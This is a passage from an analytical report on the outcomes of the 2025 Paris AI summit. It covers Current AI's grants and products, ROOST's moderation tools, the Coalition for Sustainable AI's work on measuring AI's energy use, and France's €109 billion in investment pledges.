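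The intended limit of 25% on industry funding offers some protection, because Current AI could survive if one company left. But that protection depends on governments paying their half, which they do not seem to have done so far. Industry funding has evidently not stopped Bdeir from criticising large technology companies in public. She has accused them of building multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", a criticism that could easily apply to Google, though criticising an industry is easier than publishing a damaging audit of one donor's product.

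Tisné told Kahn that the market "could go either way", towards a few firms with proprietary models or towards wider access through open ones. He wanted Current AI to fund an open-source ecosystem strong enough to tip it towards wider access. His argument does not depend on the companies' good intentions, and it is plausible for people who want to use AI or adapt a small model. It is less convincing for those who want to compete at the frontier, because anyone can use open data, and a company with a great deal of computing power can do more with it than a start-up can. AlphaFold, for example, combined open data with that kind of computing power.

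The objection is largely right about concentration, but Current AI's funding is not the main reason, since an organisation of the same size with no corporate money would have the same difficulty. Current AI could do more about concentration by controlling access to some of the data it pays for, for example by letting universities and small developers use a dataset freely while charging large companies. The French organisers' plans had allowed for both open and controlled access. Google would have a direct interest in which one Current AI chose.

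## What Current AI and the other Paris partnerships have produced

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, 16 months after Macron launched it. It spent most of 2025 setting itself up, and in July it announced a closer partnership with Morocco at a national AI conference in Rabat. Ayah Bdeir started as chief executive in January 2026, as she said at the New Delhi summit the following month (transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*, 2026).

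Current AI therefore had no permanent head for its first 11 months. A new funder often needs about that long to hire people and agree on rules, but Current AI's founders had given themselves only five years to raise $2.5 billion. More than a quarter of that time had passed when it made its first grants.

Bdeir described the plan in an interview for Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech’s grip on AI*. Current AI gives grants to people already working on public-interest AI, builds things itself when nobody else will invest because they aren't profitable, and helps groups in the field learn from one another. The two themes she had in mind were preserving cultures, which began as a concern with languages, and "frugal" AI, meaning small systems that need little power and work with a poor internet connection or none.

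### The first grants

Current AI's first funding round awarded $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that let Indigenous people in the Amazon keep their data inside their own territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. These projects cover data and accountability, two of the three areas Current AI named at its launch, and the offline tools may well count towards the third, openness.

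Several of the projects raise the question of who owns a language. For some Indigenous languages, Bdeir said, developers train models on Bible translations made by missionaries, before the communities have agreed. A community that records its own stories and publishes them openly also loses control, because any company can then copy the recordings. Keeping them private preserves that control, but fewer people can build anything useful with them. Bdeir admitted that none of the four organisations had fully solved this, but she thought it was worth paying them to work on it from the start.

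The grants totaled $3.2 million, which was 0.8% of the $400 million that Current AI's backers had committed and about 0.13% of its $2.5 billion target. The average grant was $800,000. Current AI also pays for staff and its own products, so its total spending must have been higher.

Asked whether that sum could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She has a point about languages. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a lot of recording and transcription, and a good dataset for a language with 50,000 speakers is valuable to those speakers even if nobody else uses it.

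But her answer is a better response to comparisons with Google's budget than to comparisons with Current AI's own. Donors promised $400 million because they thought small, scattered projects were not enough. According to Digital Watch's summary of the New Delhi session, Bdeir said the dominant companies were so large that any real alternative would need equally ambitious collaboration. A first round of grants can reasonably be small while a funder learns what works. If the second and third rounds are as small, it will be hard to explain why Current AI needed so much money.

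### Suno Sutra

In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, weeks after Bdeir's arrival, Current AI's own engineers showed a working prototype they had built with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme. Bdeir said building it had taken five or six weeks. The device, later called Suno Sutra, is a small black box with a microphone, a camera and a screen. It handles 22 Indian languages and does not need the internet.

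The engineers demonstrated it with an application for people with impaired vision. The user points the device at something, presses a button and asks a question aloud. Andrew Tergis, the lead engineer, explained what happens next:

1. A speech-recognition model turns the question into text in the user's language.
2. A translation model turns that text into English.
3. A large language model receives the English question together with a photograph from the camera, and writes an answer in English.
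4. The translation model turns the answer back into the user's language.
5. A text-to-speech model reads it aloud.

All this happens on a Jetson, a small computer that the American chip company NVIDIA makes for running AI outside data centres. The photograph and the recording never leave the device, which protects the user's privacy and lets it work in a village without a signal or after a storm brings down the network.

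The hard part was fitting four kinds of model into so little memory. Bhashini's engineers did it by quantisation, which means storing each of a model's weights less precisely. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight, so a model with four billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes. At four bits per weight, it needs only 2. Quantisation usually reduces accuracy because it rounds every weight, but Shailendra Pal Singh, a senior manager at Bhashini, said there was no loss in this case.

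The demonstration could not confirm this, though it would be impressive if true. The device correctly identified a Twix, a Milky Way and a KitKat on a table, but the question was in English, so it presumably did not need the translation steps. The team asked other questions in Hindi. A proper test would run the same recordings through the full and compressed models in each of the 22 languages and compare their mistakes.

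Mistakes also add up in a chain like this. If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 77% of the time. A blind person asking about a medicine bottle would need to know the real figures, which could be better or worse and are likely to vary a good deal between Hindi, which has plenty of training data, and some of the smaller languages.

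The step through English is a more basic limitation. Bdeir complained that companies train their devices mostly on Western languages, and a speaker at the launch described what can go wrong. A young woman from a tribal community in the Indian state of Jharkhand, who labelled images for AI training, recognised that an insect was good for plants, but the expected label was "harmful". If the language model has learned that the insect is a pest, Suno Sutra will give the wrong advice in Hindi, because translation does not correct such errors. Developers can replace the model, because the device is open, but someone has to collect the local knowledge first.

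Bhashini had already done much of that work for language. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, says it began in 2023 with one employee in one room. Many Indian languages had too little digital text to train a model, so Bhashini sent translators around the country to create some. It also digitised a tribal language that had no script. By February 2026 its systems were handling 15 million requests a day. India's Press Information Bureau describes Bhashini as public infrastructure that other services can use to add translation and speech without building them from scratch. Current AI mainly contributed the hardware and the work of making everything run on it. That is a sensible use of a small team, but it makes Suno Sutra better evidence of India's investment in language technology than of Current AI's.

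The prototype also depends on an American chip, though Tergis said that the software did not require it and that his team had used other processors. Abhishek Singh, an Indian organiser of the summit, told the same session that no country controls every layer of AI, from energy and chips to applications, and that sovereignty in practice means having a choice of suppliers. The device meets that standard fairly well.

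Current AI and Bhashini planned to publish the designs so that anyone could build the device or write applications for it. To encourage this, they set up a competition called VYOMA, which opened with an event on 1 June 2026, according to Bhashini's *VYOMA* (2026). The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge* lists prizes totalling up to 8 million rupees (about $83,000), plus free developer kits and help from the engineers for 20 shortlisted teams. In February Bhashini had promised $110,000, which may have included more than the prizes.

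Asianet Newsable calls Suno Sutra a "reference device", meaning a design for others to copy and adapt. That description was fair in mid-2026, when the device had worked on stage and developers could build on it, but farmers and blind students could not yet buy it.

### Alpha Chat

In July 2026 Current AI launched a chatbot, Alpha Chat, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. It is the first result of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts. The project is named after a meal to which every guest brings a dish, and each organisation likewise supplied something it already had, such as a model, safety tools or computing power.

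The model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team published the weights, as most developers of open models do, and also the training data, code and methods, so an outsider can check what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, train it again. *Apertus 1.5*, by Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke, adds that the licence allows commercial use. The developers tried to leave out personal information and the work of people who had opted out of AI training, which partly answers Bdeir's complaint about consent.

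Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open models, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The criteria were the origin of the data, openness, governance and multilingual ability. They did not include general abilities such as reasoning or writing code. That is defensible for a project about trust, but most people choose a chatbot for the quality of its answers.

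Apertus comes in two main sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Swiss AI Initiative's paper *Apertus* calls it competitive with the best open models of the same size. This is the developers' own judgement, and the comparison leaves out the many larger open models.

The model's training data covers an unusually wide range of languages. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, from Swissinfo, reports that the data includes more than 1,800 languages, among them Romansh and dialects of Swiss German, and that about 40% of it is not in English. Split equally, that 40% would give each language about 0.02% of the total, but a few large languages must take up most of it, so the model will not be fluent in all 1,800.

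The safety tools add a second layer of protection to the model's built-in safeguards. In most chatbots, such tools check what the user types and what the model writes, and block or change anything that breaks the operator's rules. They matter more with an open model, because a chatbot's operator can keep them in place even if someone has removed the built-in safeguards.

Computing power, the third layer, is the only one that an open licence does not make free. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller Apertus needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one about 140, which is more than most single AI chips have. Every answer also uses electricity. A partner can donate computing power for a prototype, but Bdeir wants a public option that is, like the World Wide Web, "available to anyone, for free". If millions of people used it, somebody would have to pay for the computing every month. Current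 AI's backers have money for that, but spending it this way would leave less for grants.

Alpha Chat differs most from commercial chatbots in its interface. It does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It displays how much time and energy a user has spent, and one click deletes all the user's data. Another view shows the tools in use during a conversation. A company that earns more when people stay longer has little reason to offer some of these features, so they are a good example of what a non-profit can do differently. Companies could also copy them fairly easily if users liked them.

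Current AI and its partners run Alpha Chat and handle its users' data, and EPFL stresses that it does neither. Someone who trusts the Swiss model therefore still has to decide whether to trust the service's operators, and publishing the training data does not help with that decision.

There is little evidence yet of how good Alpha Chat is or how many people use it. EPFL calls it experimental and presents it as proof that outside organisations can build on Apertus, and EPFL's announcement contains no test scores or user numbers. The best evidence of practical use is for Apertus itself, which the Swiss canton of Ticino decided to use to translate official documents. The translations are mainly for its migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages and needs both accuracy and privacy. Translating for civil servants is a narrower task than running a chatbot for everyone,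 and probably suits Apertus better.

By the end of October 2026 the team had introduced a second version of the chatbot, as the title of AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* indicates. The team numbered it 0.2, which usually means that software is unfinished. The project's website was still online on 1 December. Meanwhile, the Swiss developers had released Apertus 1.5, which accepts more than text, reasons through problems and follows instructions better. They also released 16 compact models under the name Apertus Mini. Models of that size could be useful for a device like Suno Sutra, although Current AI has not announced a plan to use them that way.

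By July Current AI had also made an agreement with Sakana AI, a Japanese company that was one of its original supporters. The two intend to build a shared set of open components for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries whose languages large models cover poorly. Like those communities, Japan relies heavily on foreign models, though it is rich and Japanese has far more digital text than most languages. A Japanese partner can also bring money and engineers that a small language community does not have. The agreement is a plan for future work, so it does not yet count among Current AI's products.

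The Next Web asks whether a non-profit can out-build companies that give their models away to win market share. Alpha Chat leaves that question open because its makers assembled it from parts that others had spent years developing. It does show that these parts work together and that a small organisation can persuade ten others to contribute them quickly. The founders said roughly this kind of coordination was missing in 2025, and so far Current AI has been better at it than at distributing money.

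### ROOST

ROOST, or Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a non-profit that started at the summit on 10 February 2025. It offers online platforms free software for finding and dealing with harmful material, with child sexual abuse as an early priority. Large platforms have built their own, but small ones often cannot afford to, and people who want to harm children can move to the platforms with the weakest defences.

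Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were among the founding partners. The other funders included AI Collaborative and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also support Current AI. Together the backers provided more than $27 million for the first four years, about 7% of the amount Current AI announced the next day.

ROOST has mostly made existing software available to others. One tool, Osprey, came from Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. It monitors events on a platform, such as new accounts and messages, and applies rules that the platform's staff write. A rule might flag an adult's account if it contacts dozens of children in an hour. A second tool, Coop, lets human moderators review flagged material and decide what to do with it. ROOST built Coop on technology it acquired from a start-up called Cove.

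It also advised OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025. An ordinary moderation model learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a platform writes its policy in plain language and the model checks each post against it, so a small forum can change its rules in an afternoon. This approach is slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI acknowledged that a model trained on enough labelled examples can still be more accurate.

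These tools had an important advantage over Alpha Chat because Discord had already used Osprey on a very large service before others relied on it. ROOST also had a narrower task. Its founding companies all needed such software and gained little by keeping it from one another, whereas several of Current AI's potential partners compete over the things it wants to make free. ROOST's initial funding should last until early 2029, so it was very probably still operating in late 2026.

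### The showcased projects and the work observatories

The 50 or so projects that the Paris Peace Forum selected for the summit are harder to assess as a group. They came from different countries, and each already had its own team and funders. Their selection gave them an audience of ministers and investors for a few days, but it did not create a joint programme that could still be operating in late 2026. Some have no doubt continued, but we could credit the summit for that only if we knew which of them found money or users in Paris that they would not have found otherwise.

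The network of observatories on AI and work was meant to be a longer-term project in which members would compare AI's effects on work in their countries. This could be valuable, because a country that studies only its own workers cannot easily tell whether a fall in hiring was caused by AI or by something else, such as a recession. To make the comparison, members would need to ask similar questions and count jobs in similar ways, which takes staff and money, and the Paris statement provided neither. It is unclear whether the network was still active in late 2026, or whether it had gone beyond dialogue to collecting comparable data.

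## The Coalition for Sustainable AI and the measurement of AI's energy use

Like the network of observatories on work, the Coalition for Sustainable AI began without a budget, but it has achieved more. France and its UN partners, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), gave it two aims. The first is to reduce the environmental harm from AI's use of electricity, water and materials. The second is to use AI to protect the environment, for example by mapping illegal deforestation or tracking methane emissions.

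### What joining involves

The founding document of the Coalition for Sustainable AI classes companies, associations and research institutions as "members", and governments and international organisations as "supporters". An organisation joins by filling in an online form or emailing the French environment ministry, and the coalition then puts the organisation's logo on the website.

Members' only obligation is to endorse a one-page "shared vision". The document's list of benefits starts with the chance to "Demonstrate Leadership". The coalition is not a legal entity, charges no fees and sets no targets, and members do not have to endorse one another's projects.

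In the shared vision, participants call for standard ways to measure AI's environmental impact across its life cycle, from mining to electronic waste. They also say that "mechanisms should be established" for companies to report this impact openly, but do not say who should establish them. A company can therefore join without publishing its electricity use. Participants warn that AI's footprint could exceed the planet's limits and also "pose a limit to the deployment of AI at scale", but they do not suggest that anyone should build less AI.

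The French government did the secretariat's early work, and the plan was for UN organisations and national governments to take over. The secretariat keeps the list of participants and projects and looks for conferences where they can present their work. It operates under an older UN-led group, the Coalition for Digital Environmental Sustainability (CODES).

### Who joined and who did not

The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners, including ten countries. UNEP's version of the release (2025), which has the same title, lists over 100 partners and eleven countries. The French minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, is quoted welcoming "more than 80 members, including 33 companies" in one version and more than 90 members, including 37 companies, in the other. Officials were probably revising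 the numbers as organisations signed up.

The French count is better supported because it comes with a list of members' names. The lists contain 76 companies, research bodies, associations, investors and other members, ten governments and five international organisations, for a total of 91 excluding CODES. The ten governments are those of Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The eleventh may be India, which the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Public consultation for the Indian AI Impact Summit 2026* calls a founding supporter. Both releases also mention 37 "tech companies", but the French list has 39 corporations, including the insurer Generali and the cosmetics maker L'Oréal.

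The coalition's founding members included AI developers such as Mistral, Cohere, Baidu, Naver and IBM; the chip companies Nvidia and AMD; data-centre operators such as Equinix; and the power companies EDF and Engie. The founding list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Those absences matter because a few companies do so much of the building. Five technology companies had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of research by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The summary does not name the five, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are almost certainly among them.

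Although Amazon, Google and Microsoft were absent from the coalition, staff from all three commented on drafts of Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA report behind that summary. The companies may have joined since. The coalition had about 220 members and 23 supporters by the spring of 2026, but its presentation of these totals does not include a list of members or supporters.

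### What the coalition has produced

Most of the coalition's first results came from work that the French had already organised for the summit. Thirty-six scientists, companies and public bodies contributed to a position paper on AI's environmental performance. In the Frugal AI Challenge, more than 60 teams competed to build models that used as little energy as possible for tasks such as spotting climate disinformation. Another group worked on using AI to make long environmental reports easier to search.

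Since then the coalition has mainly connected people and publicised their work. Its online hub listed 25 initiatives to make AI greener and 41 that use AI for the environment. The coordination team says it took part in nine major events in 2025, including the UN climate conference. It also started a group on AI and the oceans with more than 30 members.

A few projects could change what people buy or build. For the New Delhi summit, the coalition helped with voluntary principles that encourage governments to consider energy efficiency when they buy AI. A fuller guide for public buyers was due in the second half of 2026. The Resilient AI Challenge, which also came out of that summit, rewards teams that compress models to save energy without losing much accuracy.

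One member, Resilio, is leading an attempt to measure the impacts of large language models over their whole life, with up to 16 indicators. It hopes to finish by the Geneva summit of June 2027. The project needs data from companies at every level, from chip makers to sellers of AI applications, but by spring 2026 only one company, the cloud provider Exoscale, had confirmed it would take part.

### What to measure

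It is surprisingly hard to say how much energy an AI system uses, because people draw the boundary in different places.

Training a model happens once, whereas using it takes energy every day. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) collected published figures for both. The training figures ranged from 0.8 megawatt-hours for a tiny research model to 3,500 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The highest figure for use was about 3.4 watt-hours per query, for a model called Command-R Plus. If a model took as much energy to train as Llama 4 Scout, needed 3.4 watt-hours per query and received 50 million queries a day, the energy spent on use would overtake the energy spent on training in about 20 days. This fits an estimate by The Shift Project (2025), a French think tank on energy and climate and a founding member of the coalition, that this can happen in just a few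 weeks for the most popular chatbots.

About 60% of AI's energy goes to using models rather than training them, according to an estimate cited in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026). But the division between training and use leaves out the many experiments developers run before the final training run, and the data generation and further training that follow it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) recommends reporting the energy used at each stage, or at least how many times more energy the whole development took than the final run.

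Measurements also differ in how much of the data centre they include. The query figures above cover only the graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation, but a data centre also uses electricity for other equipment and cooling. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts servers at about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity use on average, storage and networking at around 5% each, and cooling at anything from 7% to over 30%. For each watt-hour measured at the server, the whole site may therefore use nearly 1.7.

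Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. In the IEA's average figures, computing equipment uses about 70% of a site's electricity, which gives a PUE of roughly 1.4. An efficient site comes closer to 1. A low PUE means that most of a site's electricity goes to computing, but the site may still use a lot of it.

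Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity, since a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant causes far more carbon dioxide than one from a nuclear plant. Companies can calculate the emissions from the same kilowatt-hour in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method gives a company credit for clean power it has contracted to buy, even if its data centre's local grid runs on gas. In an example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), the location-based method gives 0.49 kilograms of emissions for a model's output, and the market-based method gives 0.25 for the same output. The paper recommends that providers publish both figures.

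Water use complicates measurement further, since most of the water may never pass through the data centre. French data centres account for nearly 6 million cubic metres a year, mainly because of the power plants that supply them, according to the French competition authority's *The Autorité publishes its study on the competition issues* (2025). A data centre operator's own meters would not record the water used by those power plants. They would also miss the emissions from making the chips, which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* calls the least understood part of AI's footprint.

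### What companies do not publish

Researchers could deal with most of these complications if they had the data. Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at Hugging Face, has argued for years that AI companies withhold it. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025. Direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell as companies began to treat their best models as commercial secrets.

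They also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In May 2025, 84% of its use, measured by the amount of text, went to models with no environmental disclosure. Another 14% went to models whose developers had published enough for outsiders to make an estimate, and 2% to a model with direct figures. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who uses AI, but including the most popular chatbots would hardly raise the share of use covered by disclosure.

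Disclosure is not much better among open models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face came with any disclosure of their environmental footprint. Many of the rest are probably small variations on other models, made by people who never thought to measure it. Still, disclosure is not the norm even at Hugging Face, which is a founding member of the coalition and employs Luccioni.

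When companies do not publish figures for AI's energy use, other people circulate unreliable ones. Many journalists have written that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with ChatGPT and was talking about cost. Someone had combined his remark with a 2009 figure for the energy used by a Google search. Of 100 news articles the researchers checked, 53 repeated the claim. The researchers were just as critical of the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10%, which came from a consulting firm that did not show its calculations.

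The Coalition for Sustainable AI seems to make a similar mistake in its own position paper, where it reports that the energy needed for training rose by a factor of 750 in about two years. If that were true of a model like Llama 4 Scout, its equivalent two years earlier would have needed less than 5 megawatt-hours, only about six times as much as the tiny research model. The figure may refer to the number of calculations, which grows faster than energy use because chips become more efficient.

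Disclosure had not become much more common by late 2026. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes company reporting as largely voluntary, with inconsistent methods and little outside checking. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies describe AI risks, quotes two of the coalition's founding members. Baidu acknowledges the difficulty of building low-carbon data centres as demand for computing rises, and Salesforce acknowledges AI's use of energy and water. Neither passage includes a figure for the energy used by the company's own AI.

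### The observatory, the ratings and the standards

The most substantial tool to come out of the summit is the IEA's observatory on energy and AI. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, announced it in Paris, with a promised launch date of 10 April 2025. A large report on energy and AI came out that month, but the observatory followed later. According to the IEA, users can explore data-centre electricity consumption by region and read 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, including one on schools in Stockholm that use AI to save on heating.

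A single public source with consistent methods is useful, but the observatory cannot show what a particular company's AI consumes unless the company provides the data. The IEA's model of future demand relies mainly on industry projections of server shipments, and in April 2026 the agency was still asking for "more systematic energy consumption disclosures". That month Birol also announced a new platform for regular discussions between governments and industry on energy and AI, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

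The AI Energy Score is meant to compare the energy that individual AI models need in use, much as car buyers can compare fuel consumption. Luccioni created it, and the French government listed it among the results of the summit's challenges as the first AI performance comparator of its kind. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) argues that companies should have to provide a metric like this.

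Anyone with suitable hardware can test the energy use of a model whose weights are public, but testing a closed model requires the company's help. A model's energy rating also depends on the task. According to the IEA, making a video, reasoning through a hard problem or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A model might score well on short answers and still use a lot of energy on the tasks people actually give it.

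*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes a more practical form of disclosure, in which providers would publish energy use per token, the fragment of a word by which they bill customers. A business could then calculate its footprint from its bill. With the paper's sample figures of 0.4 watt-hours per thousand tokens read and 1.2 per thousand written, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer would use 0.8 watt-hours.

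Common standards would make such figures comparable. More than 30 organisations prepared a roadmap for the summit, covering work at three standards bodies, the ITU, ISO and IEEE. Pannier-Runacher presented the roadmap as a concrete result already achieved. More than a year later, the coalition still described the standards work as "ongoing". In the meantime, the French competition authority had found that companies had no shared method for communicating their impact. This pace is not unusual for international standards, but AI's electricity use will have changed a good deal by the time companies can apply them.

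The strongest rule comes from outside the coalition, in the EU's AI Act, which France had tried to loosen. The Act requires some documentation of the energy that models use, but the documentation does not have to be public, so it may help regulators more than researchers or customers.

### The tenfold forecast

In its press kit for the summit, the French government cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. Demand would have had to grow by about 115% a year to reach that level.

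The forecast was about AI, so the energy use of all data centres is the wrong test of it. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. Even with the same growth again in 2026, their energy use would be only about one and a half times its 2023 level.

The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Three years of growth at that rate would multiply demand by 3.4. For demand to grow tenfold in three years, it would have had to rise more than sixfold over the other two years combined. The forecast therefore looks much too high, although AI also runs in ordinary data centres and the IEA's summary gives no absolute total for AI.

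One figure is closer to the forecast. In April 2026 the IEA estimated from satellite images that the capacity of "AI factories", the newest sites designed specifically for AI, had more than tripled in 18 months. At that pace, capacity would grow about ninefold in three years. But these sites are only part of the AI sector, and their capacity is the most power they can draw, not the amount they use.

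The forecasters also had to guess at efficiency. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, while people have moved to tasks that need far more energy. Small errors about either trend can change the forecast greatly. The IEA's central projection for all data centres in 2030 was 950 terawatt-hours, whereas The Shift Project's *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2026) gives a range of 1,250 to 1,500.

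### A gigawatt campus on two grids

The announcements in Paris included plans for gigawatt campuses, data-centre sites that could each draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A campus that drew one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. Real sites use less because they rarely run at full load.

France exported 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024, and a record 92.3 terawatt-hours more in 2025, according to the grid operator, RTE. One campus at full load would use about a tenth of the 2024 surplus.

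French electricity is also very low-carbon, because over 95% of it comes from nuclear and renewable sources. In 2025, generating a kilowatt-hour emitted an average of 19.6 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. The table compares a campus supplied at that average with one on a mostly coal-fired grid, assumed to emit 800 grams per kilowatt-hour. The middle row uses an assumed 400 grams, roughly the level of a gas plant.

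| Source of the electricity | Emissions per kilowatt-hour | Emissions from 8.76 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average French generation, 2025 | 19.6 grams | About 172,000 tonnes |
| Gas plants | 400 grams | About 3.5 million tonnes |
| Coal-heavy grid | 800 grams | About 7 million tonnes |

The same campus would cause about 40 times more emissions on the coal-heavy grid. For comparison, all of France's power plants emitted 10.9 million tonnes in 2025.

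The middle row matters even for a campus in France. If the campus uses electricity that France would otherwise have exported, Italy or Germany has to get that electricity elsewhere. If gas plants supplied all of it, the campus would indirectly cause 20 times more emissions than the French average implies. The real effect is probably smaller, because the campus could use some clean power that currently goes to waste. French wind and solar farms held back about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025 when prices were negative, but much of that was available only at certain hours, and a data centre runs day and night.

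### Sustainability and the demand for data centres

At the summit, France presented AI's energy use as both a serious problem and an investment opportunity. *‘Engine of inequality’* (Milmo, 2025) reports that Bouverot opened the summit by telling delegates that AI's current trajectory was unsustainable. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that energy-intensive systems were already putting an "unsustainable strain" on the planet. In its press kit, the French government called the trajectory "untenable" and also promised data centres faster permits and access to the grid. The state agency Business France offered investors "ready to use" low-carbon sites in a brochure.

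EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, accused the French government of announcing large projects while turning "a blind eye" to the harm AI was already doing to people and the environment. EDRi joined more than 120 organisations in demanding urgent limits on AI's environmental impact.

Macron answered that France could power AI cleanly. "Here, there is no need to drill. It's plug, baby, plug," he said, joking about Donald Trump's enthusiasm for oil (Dastin and Howcroft, 2025, *Macron promotes France's electric-powered AI*). In June 2026, Clara Chappaz, by then France's AI envoy, still listed carbon-free nuclear power among the country's main advantages, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*.

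The climate argument for building a data centre campus in France is good if the campus would be built somewhere anyway. Developers in the United States are planning gas plants beside their data centres because they cannot get grid connections quickly enough, and the IEA thinks these plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. Moving one of those campuses to France would avoid a lot of emissions. But if French subsidies, permits and cheap power lead companies to build more data centres in total, the French campus adds to emissions instead of replacing a dirtier campus. Both effects are likely, and nobody has good evidence on their relative size.

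The argument also weakens as the number of projects grows. By late November 2025 RTE had allocated data centres the right to draw 14 gigawatts from the transmission grid. At full load they would use about 123 terawatt-hours a year, more than the record surplus. Developers will not build all of these projects, and those they build will draw less than their maximum. The French competition authority reported a much lower estimate of 12 to 20 terawatt-hours for all French data centres in 2030. Even so, a single gigawatt campus at full load would account for between two-fifths and three-quarters of that total.

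France needs clean electricity for other purposes too. Fossil fuels still supplied almost 56% of its final energy in 2024, mostly in transport, heating and industry, and RTE sees replacing them with electricity as the country's main climate task. For now there is enough electricity for both this switch and data centres, because drivers and factories are switching more slowly than planned. RTE wants industrial and digital projects to move faster to use the surplus. If electric cars and heat pumps spread as the government hopes, they will eventually compete with data centres for power.

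Clean electricity does not reduce the water, land and materials that data centres need, or deal with old hardware. The coalition's members have many ideas for reducing these, but many sell electricity, chips or space in data centres and would lose business if people used less AI. The Shift Project is one of the few to say that designers should sometimes drop an AI feature. Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026) reports that the French minister Anne Le Hénanff called sustainable AI an imperative in New Delhi a year later. By then France had given companies many reasons to build data centres on its territory, but the coalition it had founded still did not require any of them to publish how much energy their AI used.

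## The €109 billion of investment pledged to France

On 9 February 2025, the evening before the summit opened, Macron announced on French television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France. He repeated the figure at the Grand Palais the next day. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, described the money as private, both French and foreign, and said all of it would be "confirmed" during the summit.

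By May, French officials were describing the €109 billion more cautiously, as "intentions d'investissement" (investment intentions), in the press kit for Choose France (2025), a yearly event where ministers court foreign companies.

The later description is accurate, because the €109 billion was the sum of what about a dozen investors said they planned to invest, each with its own timetable and conditions. Calling the money "private" was also imprecise, because the largest pledge came from an agreement between two governments. That pledge was to come through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and the French public investment bank Bpifrance later joined as a partner.

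### What was in the total

Stargardter compiled the most useful breakdown for Reuters from information given by the Élysée and the companies, but it omits some investors. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* adds the French telecoms group Iliad, and the business magazine Managers adds Prologis, an American owner of warehouses and data centres. The table combines these lists with the investors' own announcements.

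| Investor | Sum | Purpose | Period | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30 billion to €50 billion | AI campus of up to one gigawatt | Not specified | Framework agreement between governments |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | AI infrastructure, including €15 billion for data centres | To 2030 | Stated intention, presented as a partnership with the government |
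| Fluidstack (UK) | €10 billion | First phase of a one-gigawatt supercomputer | Operational in 2026 | Memorandum of understanding |
| Amazon (US) | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure | To 2031 | Stated intention, partly announced in May 2024 |
| Digital Realty (US) | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille | Not specified | Stated intention |
| Prologis (US) | More than €5 billion | Mainly data centres near Paris | To 2035 | Stated intention |
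| Apollo (US) | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | Energy for AI | Not specified | First instalment provided |
| Iliad (France) | €3 billion | AI infrastructure | Not specified | Stated intention |
| Equinix (US) | €0.75 billion | Ten data centres around Paris and one in Bordeaux | Not specified | Stated intention |
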